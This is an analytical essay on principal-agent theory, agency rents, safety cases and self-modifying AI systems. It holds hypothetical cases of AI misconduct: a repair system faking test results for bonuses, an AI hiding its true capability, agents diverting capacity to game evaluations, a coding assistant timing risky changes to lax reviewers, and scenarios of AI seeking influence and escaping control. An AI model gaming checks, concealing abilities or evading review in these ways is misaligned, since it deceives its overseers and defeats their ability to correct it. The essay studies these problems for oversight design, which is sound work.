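The system gains 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 on average by faking, compared with 5 for honest effort, so it fakes. The company pays 9.9 on average and gets nothing for it. It goes from a gain of 81 to a loss of 9.9, a drop of 90.9, while the system is only 3.9 better off. The agency rent, which measures what the agent gains, is therefore a poor guide here to what the principal loses.

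The basic model can't produce this loss because its contractor can only try or not try. With a bonus of 10, the company's worst average result is therefore 45 (half of 100, minus expected pay of 5). That floor comes from assuming the contractor has only these two actions, not from studying contractors, so anyone who cites the model as evidence that losses from delegation are modest is relying on that assumption.

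A bigger bonus would not help. The advantage of faking over honest effort is 0.09b + 3, which is positive for every bonus and grows with it. What would help depends on which part of the capability gap the company can close:

| What the company can do | Its best contract | What it keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't thought of faking | A bonus of 10, as it wrongly believes | −9.9 |
| It knows about faking but catches 1% of fakes | No bonus | 50 |
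| It knows about faking and catches 40% of fakes | A bonus of 10 | 81, minus the cost of inspection |

At a detection rate of 40%, faking earns the system 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, the same as honest effort. If the company caught only 1% of fakes, it would need a penalty of 390 for each one caught, 39 times the bonus, to make faking no more profitable than honest effort. Limited liability rules out a penalty that large.

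The system in this example is both adversarial and more capable than the company's engineers. A contractor of ordinary ability might be just as willing to cheat, but the engineers would know most of the available tricks and what to look for. The system's greater capability is why an action can be missing from the company's list or hard to recognise afterwards.

### The dispute over smarter agents

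In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could go wrong without any sudden takeover. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and much worse at helping Bob work out whether he should. Christiano argued that as AI does more of the world's work, measurable substitutes will displace what people want. Police systems will reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security, and advisers will manipulate investors who want to do good into believing that they have. In the second part of his scenario, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as that serves them, but eventually many of them fail together and people can't recover control.

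Robin Hanson quoted this scenario and disputed it in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read Christiano as predicting that AI agents would collect such large rents, and serve people so badly, that people would have been better off never using them. He knew of nothing in the economic research on agency to support that. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when actions are hidden, outcomes are noisy, agents are hard to replace or agents can coordinate, but not when agents are smarter. Agents in the standard models reason perfectly and still earn only modest rents. Hanson expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. In the repair example, doubling the value of the repair and the cost of effort does double everything else, including the rent and the company's profit.

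He also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable managers, and he suspected that the child does better.

The basic model supports him, within its limits. If a more skilled contractor's efforts succeed 99% of the time instead of 90%, the necessary bonus falls to about 8.2 and the rent to about 4.1, while the company keeps 90.9 instead of 81. But in these models a perfect reasoner only picks the best option from a list that the principal also has, so the models can't represent an agent that is cleverer because it finds new options. A reader of the exchange observed that "has not found" is equally true if no economist has ever looked, since a model that assumes unlimited rationality has no parameter for intelligence that anyone could increase.

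Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He cited Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and then probably had him killed, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Economists study agents who work under strong institutions that punish flagrant abuse, but where institutions are weak, agents have often taken everything. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI agents, which is a separate question, and he would not count on them to do so.

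Other readers objected that Armstrong had collected only the failures. To show that a capability gap makes agents more dangerous, we would need to know whether advisers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones. This is a fair objection to using the monarchs as evidence about the gap, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's narrower point. Even one deposed king shows that a principal can lose far more than a rent, an outcome the usual models don't include.

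### Carlier and Davidson's review

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed what principal-agent research could show about AI risk. They searched the literature, consulted several contract theorists and asked Christiano what his scenario implied. Then they examined that scenario separately from the older fear that a very capable system will cause a catastrophe in a way its designers did not anticipate.

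Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually high rents. In his scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents, and the trouble comes later, when they have accumulated enough wealth and influence to outweigh people. Principal-agent models measure the size of a rent but don't cover what the agent does with it. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the death is not an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson therefore found the theory consistent with Christiano's scenario, and thought that new models could help estimate the rents. But the theory provides no evidence about whether AI systems would use their rents to take control.

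Carlier and Davidson concluded that principal-agent theory has very little to offer on accidents. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Almost all principal-agent models exclude accidents of this kind because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson grant that rents in these models are typically modest, but point out that the models typically leave out actions with catastrophic consequences that the principal doesn't know about. The set-up that Dütting and colleagues describe also assumes that no outcome is worth less than zero to the principal, so the most the principal can lose by delegating is the agent's pay.

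Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding unawareness to the models would help much. If a modeller assumes that the principal has overlooked a disastrous action that the agent prefers, the disaster follows directly from that assumption. The real disagreement is about whether designers will overlook such actions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks simple terms in a system's objective can rule these actions out, and no agency model can show whether he is right.

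Hanson disagreed, arguing that ordinary employers overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to model unawareness if it explained much about real agency problems. He added that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, and nobody thinks it useless. His reply shows that models of unawareness could be worth building, but until someone builds them, the modest rents in existing models are no evidence about overlooked actions.

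The review ranks five general difficulties with borrowing the theory, starting with the most serious:

1. Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the agent.
2. Results are brittle, so a finding from one model may not hold in the next.
3. Agency rents leave out many of the harms that people worry about.
4. Most models assume that someone can enforce contracts.
5. Most models assume that agents work for pay.

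For the top item, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Economists who model limited reasoning usually limit both sides equally, or study a shrewd firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

The repair example shows how brittle the results are, and why we can't say in general how large AI agency rents are. Suppose we change only the chance that the repair works without effort. At 10% the rent is 0.5, at 50% it is 5, and at 70% it is 14. At 80% the company would need to offer a bonus of 40, so it does better to offer none, and the rent is zero.

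An early version of the review said that agents will earn rents because their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, pointed to a model that has both features but in which agents earn no rents. He also asked why competition between agents would not eliminate rents. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and changed "will" to "could".

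We can check Dai's point about monitoring with the repair example. Suppose the contractor receives 5 if the repair works and pays the company 5 if it fails. The difference between the two outcomes is still 10, so the contractor still has reason to make the effort. But expected pay is now 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, which just covers the cost of effort. The rent is gone, even though the company can observe no more than before. The rent comes from hidden effort combined with a limit on what the contractor can lose.

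Competition removes the rent only by getting around limited liability. A rival who offers to do the job for a bonus of 8 would not make the effort, and the company should realise this. Rivals could eliminate the rent by paying the company 5 in advance, but then a contractor whose repair fails loses 5. An AI system without assets can't make that payment, so the assumption of limited liability may fit AI systems even better than it fits contractors.

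Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was a smaller problem than Armstrong did. They granted that nobody could enforce a contract against a system that police and armies can't restrain. But they argued that people will promptly realise if they can't enforce contracts with AI systems and will stop using those systems, so we should expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people do use AI.

One reader replied that this assumes part of what is in dispute, and the repair example suggests the reader was right. When the system starts faking results, the company sees the success rate rise from 90% to 99%, so it would probably give the system more work. People abandon an agent when they can see that it has failed them, so this defence of enforceability works only if they can judge the results.

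Another reader thought enforcement was irrelevant because people will direct AI systems by shaping what the systems want, not by signing contracts with them. The difficulty is then in training rather than in the courts, and a developer still has to find out whether the trained system wants what the developer intended.

A reader who recommended the review complained only that Carlier and Davidson had not documented their search. Several of their conclusions rest on their not finding relevant papers, and without the search terms nobody can repeat the search or see what it might have missed. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) allows a partial check, because it describes earlier models in which one side of a deal is unaware of something. The side that designs the contract is better informed in three models from 2012 and 2013, while the other side is better informed in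 others, including ones from 2020, 2021 and 2024. This is broadly what one would expect if the review was right when it appeared and economists have since begun to fill the gap.

### Contracts for a principal who doesn't know every action

Economists had made progress with incomplete lists before the review. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the best guarantee whatever the others are. He assumed that both sides care only about their average gains, that pay can't fall below zero, and that at least one known action is worth more than it costs. He proved that the principal can then get the best guarantee from a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the output.

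*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains why this works. If the agent's share is α, then for every dollar the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α dollars, whatever the agent did. The bonus of 10 on a repair worth 100 sets α at 10%, so the company keeps nine dollars for each one it pays. Honest effort leaves the contractor with 5. An unlisted action will tempt the contractor only if it also leaves at least 5, so the contractor's expected pay must be at least 5 and the company must keep at least 45.

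Suppose the contractor discovers a shortcut that costs 0.5 and works 70% of the time. It leaves the contractor with 6.5, so the contractor takes it. The company then keeps 63 instead of 81, but Carroll's guarantee still holds.

The guarantee fails when the system fakes a repair, because the company then pays a tenth of the value shown in the tests rather than a tenth of the value it receives. Carroll's theorem removes the need to list every action, but it relies even more heavily on the principal being able to measure the output. It suits a principal who doesn't know how the agent works but can judge what it delivers. An AI system that can find unexpected methods may also be able to produce results that only look good, and the theorem helps only with the unexpected methods.

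A principal might also learn about new actions over time. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) extends Carroll's approach to a principal who hires a series of agents and can observe what each one does. An action that one agent reveals may be available to the next, so the principal can revise the contract. This works only if the principal can recognise an action when they see it and past agents are a guide to future ones. Past agents may not be a guide if each new AI model can do things that the last one couldn't.

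*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) shows when an agent won't explain what it can do. In the paper's model, the principal hasn't thought of some of the types of agent that might take the job, and the agent can choose to mention them. If the principal has overlooked only agents with lower costs than expected, no agent has an interest in mentioning them, and the principal learns nothing.

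The repair example contains a similar incentive. Suppose effort costs an AI system 1, but the company believes it costs 4. With a bonus of 10, the system gains 8. If the company knew the true cost, it could cut the bonus to 2.5, and the system would gain only 1.25. A system that values the bonus would therefore keep quiet about its ability. This is one of the few models in which the principal has the kind of disadvantage that worries AI researchers. Its result is not obvious from its assumptions, which counts in favour of Hanson's view that such models are worth building. However, the principal's only loss is overpayment, and the model still assumes that the agent wants to be paid and that the parties will honour the contract.

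The agent can also be the less aware party. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which cites growing cooperation between people and AI as a motive for studying contracts, the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken about it. An auditor should check which party knows more before borrowing a result from any of these papers.

### Recent work on AI agents

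*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both the economic theory and the law of agency to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Kolt considers a user who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user knows less than the system about what it is doing, hasn't said which methods are off limits, and may not learn that it has delegated part of the job to other systems. Lawyers and economists have long dealt with such problems, and Kolt thinks their concepts of hidden information, authority, loyalty and delegation carry over well.

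He is much less confident about the remedies. Firms motivate people with money, but AI systems don't necessarily care about money. Developers could perhaps build systems that do, but a system that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it acted for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. Threats have a similar drawback, because a system that valued its freedom enough to fear losing it might also resist being shut down. Human supervisors can't keep up with systems that work much faster than they do, and AI supervisors could fail in the same ways as the systems they supervise.

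Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many AI agents fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer service system that misstates a company's refund policy has no bad motive for incentives to correct. He would make the people who design, operate and use AI agents liable for harm. This approach still assumes that penalties change behavior, but it applies them to people, who usually do respond to them. It also still assumes that courts can establish what happened, so Kolt wants better records of what AI agents do.

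Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, likewise argue that language models don't meet all the theory's criteria for an agent. A model's behaviour can change when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Anyone who wants to adjust the model's incentives also has to find out what motivates it, or assume that it responds as a person would. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats responsiveness to incentives as something to measure. A contract is an incentive only if it can change the agent's behaviour, so developers should test how strongly the agent responds before they rely on a theoretical model that assumes it does.

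Other researchers want to use more of the theory. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one AI model assigns tasks to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others see, and they may withhold information or distort what they report if they have their own goals. Economists call it *moral hazard* when an agent hides what it does on the job, and *adverse selection* when it hides what kind of agent it is before getting the job. Rauba and colleagues map these onto two kinds of scheming, one in which a model secretly works against its principal now and another in which it behaves well until people trust it with more power.

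To show how incentives could help, Rauba and colleagues describe a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard an employee works. A bonus of $100 for a rich find persuades the employee to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The employee has two possible actions, as in the repair example before the AI system arrived, and the owner can recognise gold. The example therefore excludes the scheming that they want the theory to prevent, which by their definition includes distorting the information that the principal uses to judge the work.

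Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that agents maximise something. They argue that it may suit language models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But a model trained to optimise one objective may not consistently pursue that objective, or any other, in use, and the sensitivity to wording that Gabison and Xian describe suggests that some models don't. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. Their classification of scheming can still help people decide what to look for, but the remedies depend on such a contract.

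The theory fits best when the agent is a business that sells AI services. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent privately chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend, and receives a share of the value it produces. Simple learning algorithms playing the two roles settled close to the contracts that the theory predicted. This setup keeps almost all of the old assumptions. The agent has a bank account and a known menu of choices, and the principal can measure quality because the experiments use mathematics problems and other test questions with known answers. Someone who buys summaries of legal documents and can't check them has no such way to measure quality.

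The most ambitious recent model gives up contracts altogether. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The owner knows exactly what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent diverts an amount b such that

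m × P = ψ / (b₀ + b)

where P is the profit from one more unit of useful work and m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. The right-hand side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the score, and the constants ψ and b₀ set how quickly this declines.

With ψ at 10, b₀ at 1, P at 2 and no risk of disaster, the agent diverts 4 units. Pinter identifies two forces that change this amount. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If P rises to 2.5 as a result, diversion falls to 3. But widespread diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. If m falls to 0.8 while P stays at 2, diversion rises to 5.25. Depending on which force is stronger, the economy can settle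 with little diversion or a lot.

Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the estimates come from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The result about market discipline also requires the agent to care about both its score and the firm's profit. If it cared only about its score, wages and prices would not affect it.

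Pinter's owner is weaker than the agent only in being unable to enforce instructions. The owner still knows what the agent wants and both of the things it might do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that models of delegation in which the principal knows the agent's bias are unrealistic for AI systems. An owner who didn't know that the unauthorised task existed would see capacity disappear without knowing where to look for it.

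Pinter extends the model to let owners pay for verification, which makes diversion less attractive. When every firm does this, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. People are better off if firms fund the checks by buying slightly less AI capacity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that as AI makes doing the work cheap, checking it and taking responsibility for it will become scarce and well paid.

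The company in the repair example needed to catch 40% of fakes to make honest effort as rewarding as faking. It could estimate its detection rate by planting 100 fake repairs and counting how many its inspectors find. Even if they find 60, the company may not be safe, because its own engineers would have designed all 100. The test measures how well inspectors catch tricks that people at the company can think of. A more capable system could use others, and the company would have no estimate of how often its inspectors would catch those.

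## When the controlled system changes itself

Even if the company learns how often its AI system fakes a repair, that figure describes the system its engineers tested. By the time a manager relies on the figure, the developer may have released a new version, or the system may have written notes for itself that change how it works.

Most engineering methods assume that the system people analysed is the system that will run. The last of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps makes the same assumption. It is reasonable for a bridge, which rusts slowly and in places inspectors know about, and whose layout changes only when people change it.

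### Who makes the change

An auditor should first ask who can change the AI system, because this largely determines who will know that earlier evidence is out of date.

Often the developer changes the system by training a new version, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to another database. This breaks the same assumption as when the system modifies itself, but the developer at least knows the date of each change and can keep the old version for comparison.

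Some systems also change their own memory and tools. They keep notes, write reusable scripts, and set up other agents to do part of the work. Suppose a coding assistant notes that one reviewer approves almost anything late on a Friday, and starts submitting its riskier changes then. The underlying model hasn't changed, so the version number hasn't either, and nobody has announced an update.

A system can also contribute to its own training or to its successors. It might write the training code, grade the examples that the next version learns from, or choose which experiments to run. The effects may appear months later in a different system, mixed with the effects of people's work, so even a careful developer may struggle to trace them.

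### What exists in 2026

Developers change their systems constantly. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff were using unreleased models in their research. A test report on the July model was therefore two models out of date by the end of October. Memory and tools also change routinely. ChatGPT has carried memories from one conversation to another since 2024, and coding assistants commonly write scripts and instruction files that they read again in later sessions.

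Anthropic's model, Claude, helps to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its tools fail to attribute some of Claude's lines and because other software generated part of the rest. The figure doesn't mean that Claude wrote 80% of its successor, since the codebase presumably includes a lot of product software, and a line of interface code counts the same as a line that trains a model.

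The figures for research are lower. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

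Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, although Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. To measure this judgement, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

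In one safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment in a study of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about a system that could design and develop its own successor without people.

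Anthropic already faces the two-signature problem. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, so Claude now routinely checks code that Claude wrote. Engineers also review code, but they have become a bottleneck. Anthropic estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, and a reviewer may do worse on bugs written by a copy of itself.

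METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks studying some of this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express reports that people still control the research and mostly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

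Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already said in January that information on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping up with its pace. An auditor can safely assume that today's models help to build their successors, but has much less evidence for judging how soon they might do so alone.

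### Evidence that expires

By the rule of three, a developer who runs a system 3,000 times without a failure can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. After 500 runs without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is about one in 167.

Now suppose the system changes after every 500 runs, and that results from before a change no longer count.

| Clean runs in total | Version now running | Limit if all runs count | Limit if only this version's runs count |
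|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1st | 1 in 167 | 1 in 167 |
| 1,500 | 3rd | 1 in 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 6th | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 167 |
| 6,000 | 12th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 167 |

The developer never gets beyond one in 167, however long testing continues. Just after each change there is no limit, because the new version hasn't run yet.

The 3,000 runs do put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the average failure rate of the first six versions, but a single version could be much worse than the average. If all six versions failed once in 1,000 runs, they would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. The chance would be the same if the first five versions were perfect and the sixth, the only one still in use, failed once in 167 runs.

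Throwing away all the earlier evidence is usually too strict. The developer could instead multiply the weight of earlier runs by a fraction w each time the system changes. After many changes, the record just before the next change counts as 500/(1 − w) runs of the current version. If w is one half, that is 1,000 runs, which supports a limit of about one in 333. To support a limit of one in 1,000, w would have to be five sixths.

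The clean runs don't show what w should be. To set w, the developer needs a separate reason to think that the old results still apply.

The best reason to carry over evidence from before a change is that the change can't affect the behaviour in question. If the developer has only changed the font of the system's answers, all 3,000 runs still count. It is much harder to rule out an effect from further training. Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who assumed that such training would affect only coding would have carried over evidence that no longer applied.

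Evidence about a separate safeguard can also remain valid after the AI system changes. Suppose a simple program blocks every payment above $10,000, whatever the system requests. Tests of that program still count as long as the system can't alter the program or find a way around it, such as splitting one payment into several.

Otherwise, the developer can run the tests again, which is much faster for software than for aircraft. If each test takes a minute, 100 machines can repeat all 3,000 in half an hour. Expiring evidence is therefore a serious problem mainly where nobody can repeat the trials quickly, for example because they consist of months of real use or an expert has to judge each result. Repeated tests also lose value if the system has kept notes on them or can recognise them as tests.

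A developer might point out that earlier updates did no harm. This is relevant, but each update then counts as a trial too, and there are seldom many. Twenty harmless updates in a row show only that fewer than about one update in seven does harm. They show even less if people made those updates and the system itself will make the next one.

A system that takes notes after every task is even harder to test because, strictly speaking, nobody observes the same system twice. The developer can instead treat the model and its note-taking rules as the system, and a whole period of use as one run. To show that fewer than one assistant in 1,000 goes wrong in its first month, the developer would need 3,000 clean month-long runs, or 250 years of use. The developer can save time by running many copies at once or by simulating a month of use in a shorter period. But using a simulation requires a reason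 to believe that the assistant learns the same things from simulated colleagues and tasks as it would from real ones.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they fitted large statistical models of whole economies to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the data came from how people behaved under the old policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the models rely on.

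Suppose unemployment, in per cent, equals 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). For years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies a little around that. An economist finds in the data that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore raises inflation to 6%, hoping to lower unemployment to 4%.

At first this works. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 6%. The formula was true throughout. The economist's mistake was to leave out expectations, which had never varied enough to show up in the data.

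The same can happen with an AI system that learns from how people treat it. Suppose staff review every change that a coding system writes, and only 1% of its changes lack proper tests. A manager concludes that the system is careful and cuts review to one change in 20. But the system keeps notes on which changes the company accepts, and under full review they showed that reviewers sent back changes without proper tests. Now 19 out of 20 such changes go through, and the system can finish more work by leaving the tests out, so the 1% figure from full review is no longer accurate.

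In Lucas's argument, people respond to government policy without trying to defeat the government. The coding system could likewise respond to its reviewers without trying to defeat them, since it may only be learning what counts as finished work. So an auditor who has ruled out an adversary still has to ask whether the system will change its behavior in response to a policy based on its record.

Lucas wanted economists to base their models on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. An AI developer could similarly try to model how the system learns, rather than what it has learned. This is good advice if how the system learns stays fixed, but a system that contributes to its own training may also change how it learns.

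Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models built on supposedly fundamental parameters were less stable than the older models Lucas had criticised. So a record may still be useful to an auditor after a policy changes. The company could cut review for a tenth of its projects and see whether the system's work gets worse. The trial would have to last long enough for the system to learn the new rules, since the inflation policy would also have looked like a success early in a trial.

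### Agents that are part of their environment

A system that can change itself also has to predict its own later behaviour, and standard decision theory offers little help with this. In that theory, an agent considers each available action, estimates how likely each outcome is under that action, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The actions affect the world but not the way the agent evaluates them.

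*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what this leaves out. It compares the standard agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. The player may be able to hold a complete model of the game in mind without having to include themselves in it, and they don't have to consider moves that would change how they think.

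Real agents are part of the world they act on. They are smaller than their environment, so they can't model all of it in detail. They are made of the same material as everything else, so events in the environment, including their own actions, can change how they reason. Suppose a company asks a coding system to simplify its software, and the files include the system's notes and the program that decides which notes it reads. The system can't treat those files like the rest of the software, because editing them could change how it reasons later.

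People often conclude from decision theory that an agent will usually try to keep its present goals when it modifies itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued this on the grounds that a later version with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Their argument shows only that the agent has a motive to preserve its goals, which isn't enough to conclude that a well-behaved model will build well-behaved successors. If the agent can't tell which changes would preserve its goals, it still has the motive, but we can't infer from that what its successors will be like.

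An agent may find this difficult because it can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. If it could, it would be able to do the same things itself. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and Demski and Garrabrant describe a result in logic that makes such trust surprisingly hard to justify.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that an action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, the agent tries to prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T can prove "if T proves S, then S" for a statement S, then T can already prove S. An agent that could prove this guarantee for every action could therefore prove every action safe, even disastrous ones. So if T proves only true things, the agent can't prove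 the guarantee in T, and by this standard it can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could only approve one whose system is weaker still.

No AI system in general use decides what to do by proving theorems, and researchers have partly avoided the logical obstacle by replacing proof with probability. People also hire colleagues smarter than themselves without proof that they reason soundly, relying on their track records instead. But a successor that nobody has built yet has no track record, and its predecessor's record is evidence only if there is a reason to think it carries over. The agent then faces the same problem as the developer with 3,000 clean runs.

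Anthropic raises a related concern that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. If each version passes on a desired disposition with a probability of 95%, and nobody repairs the failures, the disposition has about a 60% chance of surviving ten versions. This calculation illustrates how much depends on developers continuing to find the failures. It isn't a forecast, because developers do test each version and correct what they find.

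### Safety cases and what their borrowers left out

Safety cases are the clearest example of a framework with an established answer to the problem of change. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Offshore energy companies in Britain have had to produce them under regulations from 1992, and industries from car making to healthcare now use them.

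A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it down into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. Engineers often draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which about three quarters of British military aircraft used by 2014. A simple case for the company's coding system might contain these steps:

1. The system is acceptably safe for work on payment software.
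2. This is because the company has identified the ways in which the system could cause harm and controls each of them.
3. One such harm is a hidden flaw, and the system writes one in fewer than one change in 1,000.
4. The evidence is 3,000 trials without a hidden flaw.

Researchers began to propose safety cases for the most advanced AI models in 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen published one influential framework and Buhl and colleagues published another. Both groups justify safety cases partly by pointing out that safety-critical industries already use them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since written sketches and templates that build on the framework by Clymer and colleagues.

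Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering side, object that AI safety cases often omit much of what the industries do. Engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Many AI safety cases justify only the decision to deploy a finished model. Their main argument is that the developer has looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it.

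The difference is easiest to see with an aircraft engine. An engine is safe because engineers made a long series of careful decisions about its design and manufacture. Tests, such as those that check what happens when birds hit it, are only one step in the argument that it is safe. A comparable argument for an AI model would cover what the developer removed from the training data, whether it chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, and how it will handle problems that appear after release. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument for two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

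They also argue that if the reason for using safety cases is their success in other industries, that reason supports only a version that keeps the techniques those industries rely on.

Engineers in the source field maintain a safety case precisely because systems change. An auditor who read only the AI version could miss this. They would find the assumption that the model in use is still the model that people examined, see that the safety conclusion fails without it, and might decide that safety cases are useless for systems that change. The auditor should therefore compare the borrowed version with the original before testing its assumptions, and check whether the borrowers dropped a feature that would have helped. Bloomfield and Rushby made a similar complaint about "Guaranteed Safe" AI.

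Restoring the feature doesn't finish the audit, because a maintained safety case assumes that somebody notices each important change and revises the argument in time. That is realistic when the developer makes the change, but much less so when an AI system adds a line to its own notes. The volume of activity makes such changes harder to notice. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, designed partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

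An engineer can explain why a thicker engine blade is more likely to survive a bird strike, but AI developers usually can't explain in the same way why a particular choice of training data will prevent deception. A record of careful decisions therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about an engine.

The source field has not always followed its own principles either. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. Engineers had added permanent refuelling equipment long after the aircraft entered service, but many of those responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They relied on old evidence without asking whether it still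 applied after the change. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents like this safety case, which only confirm what people already believe.

### Replies and a separate criticism

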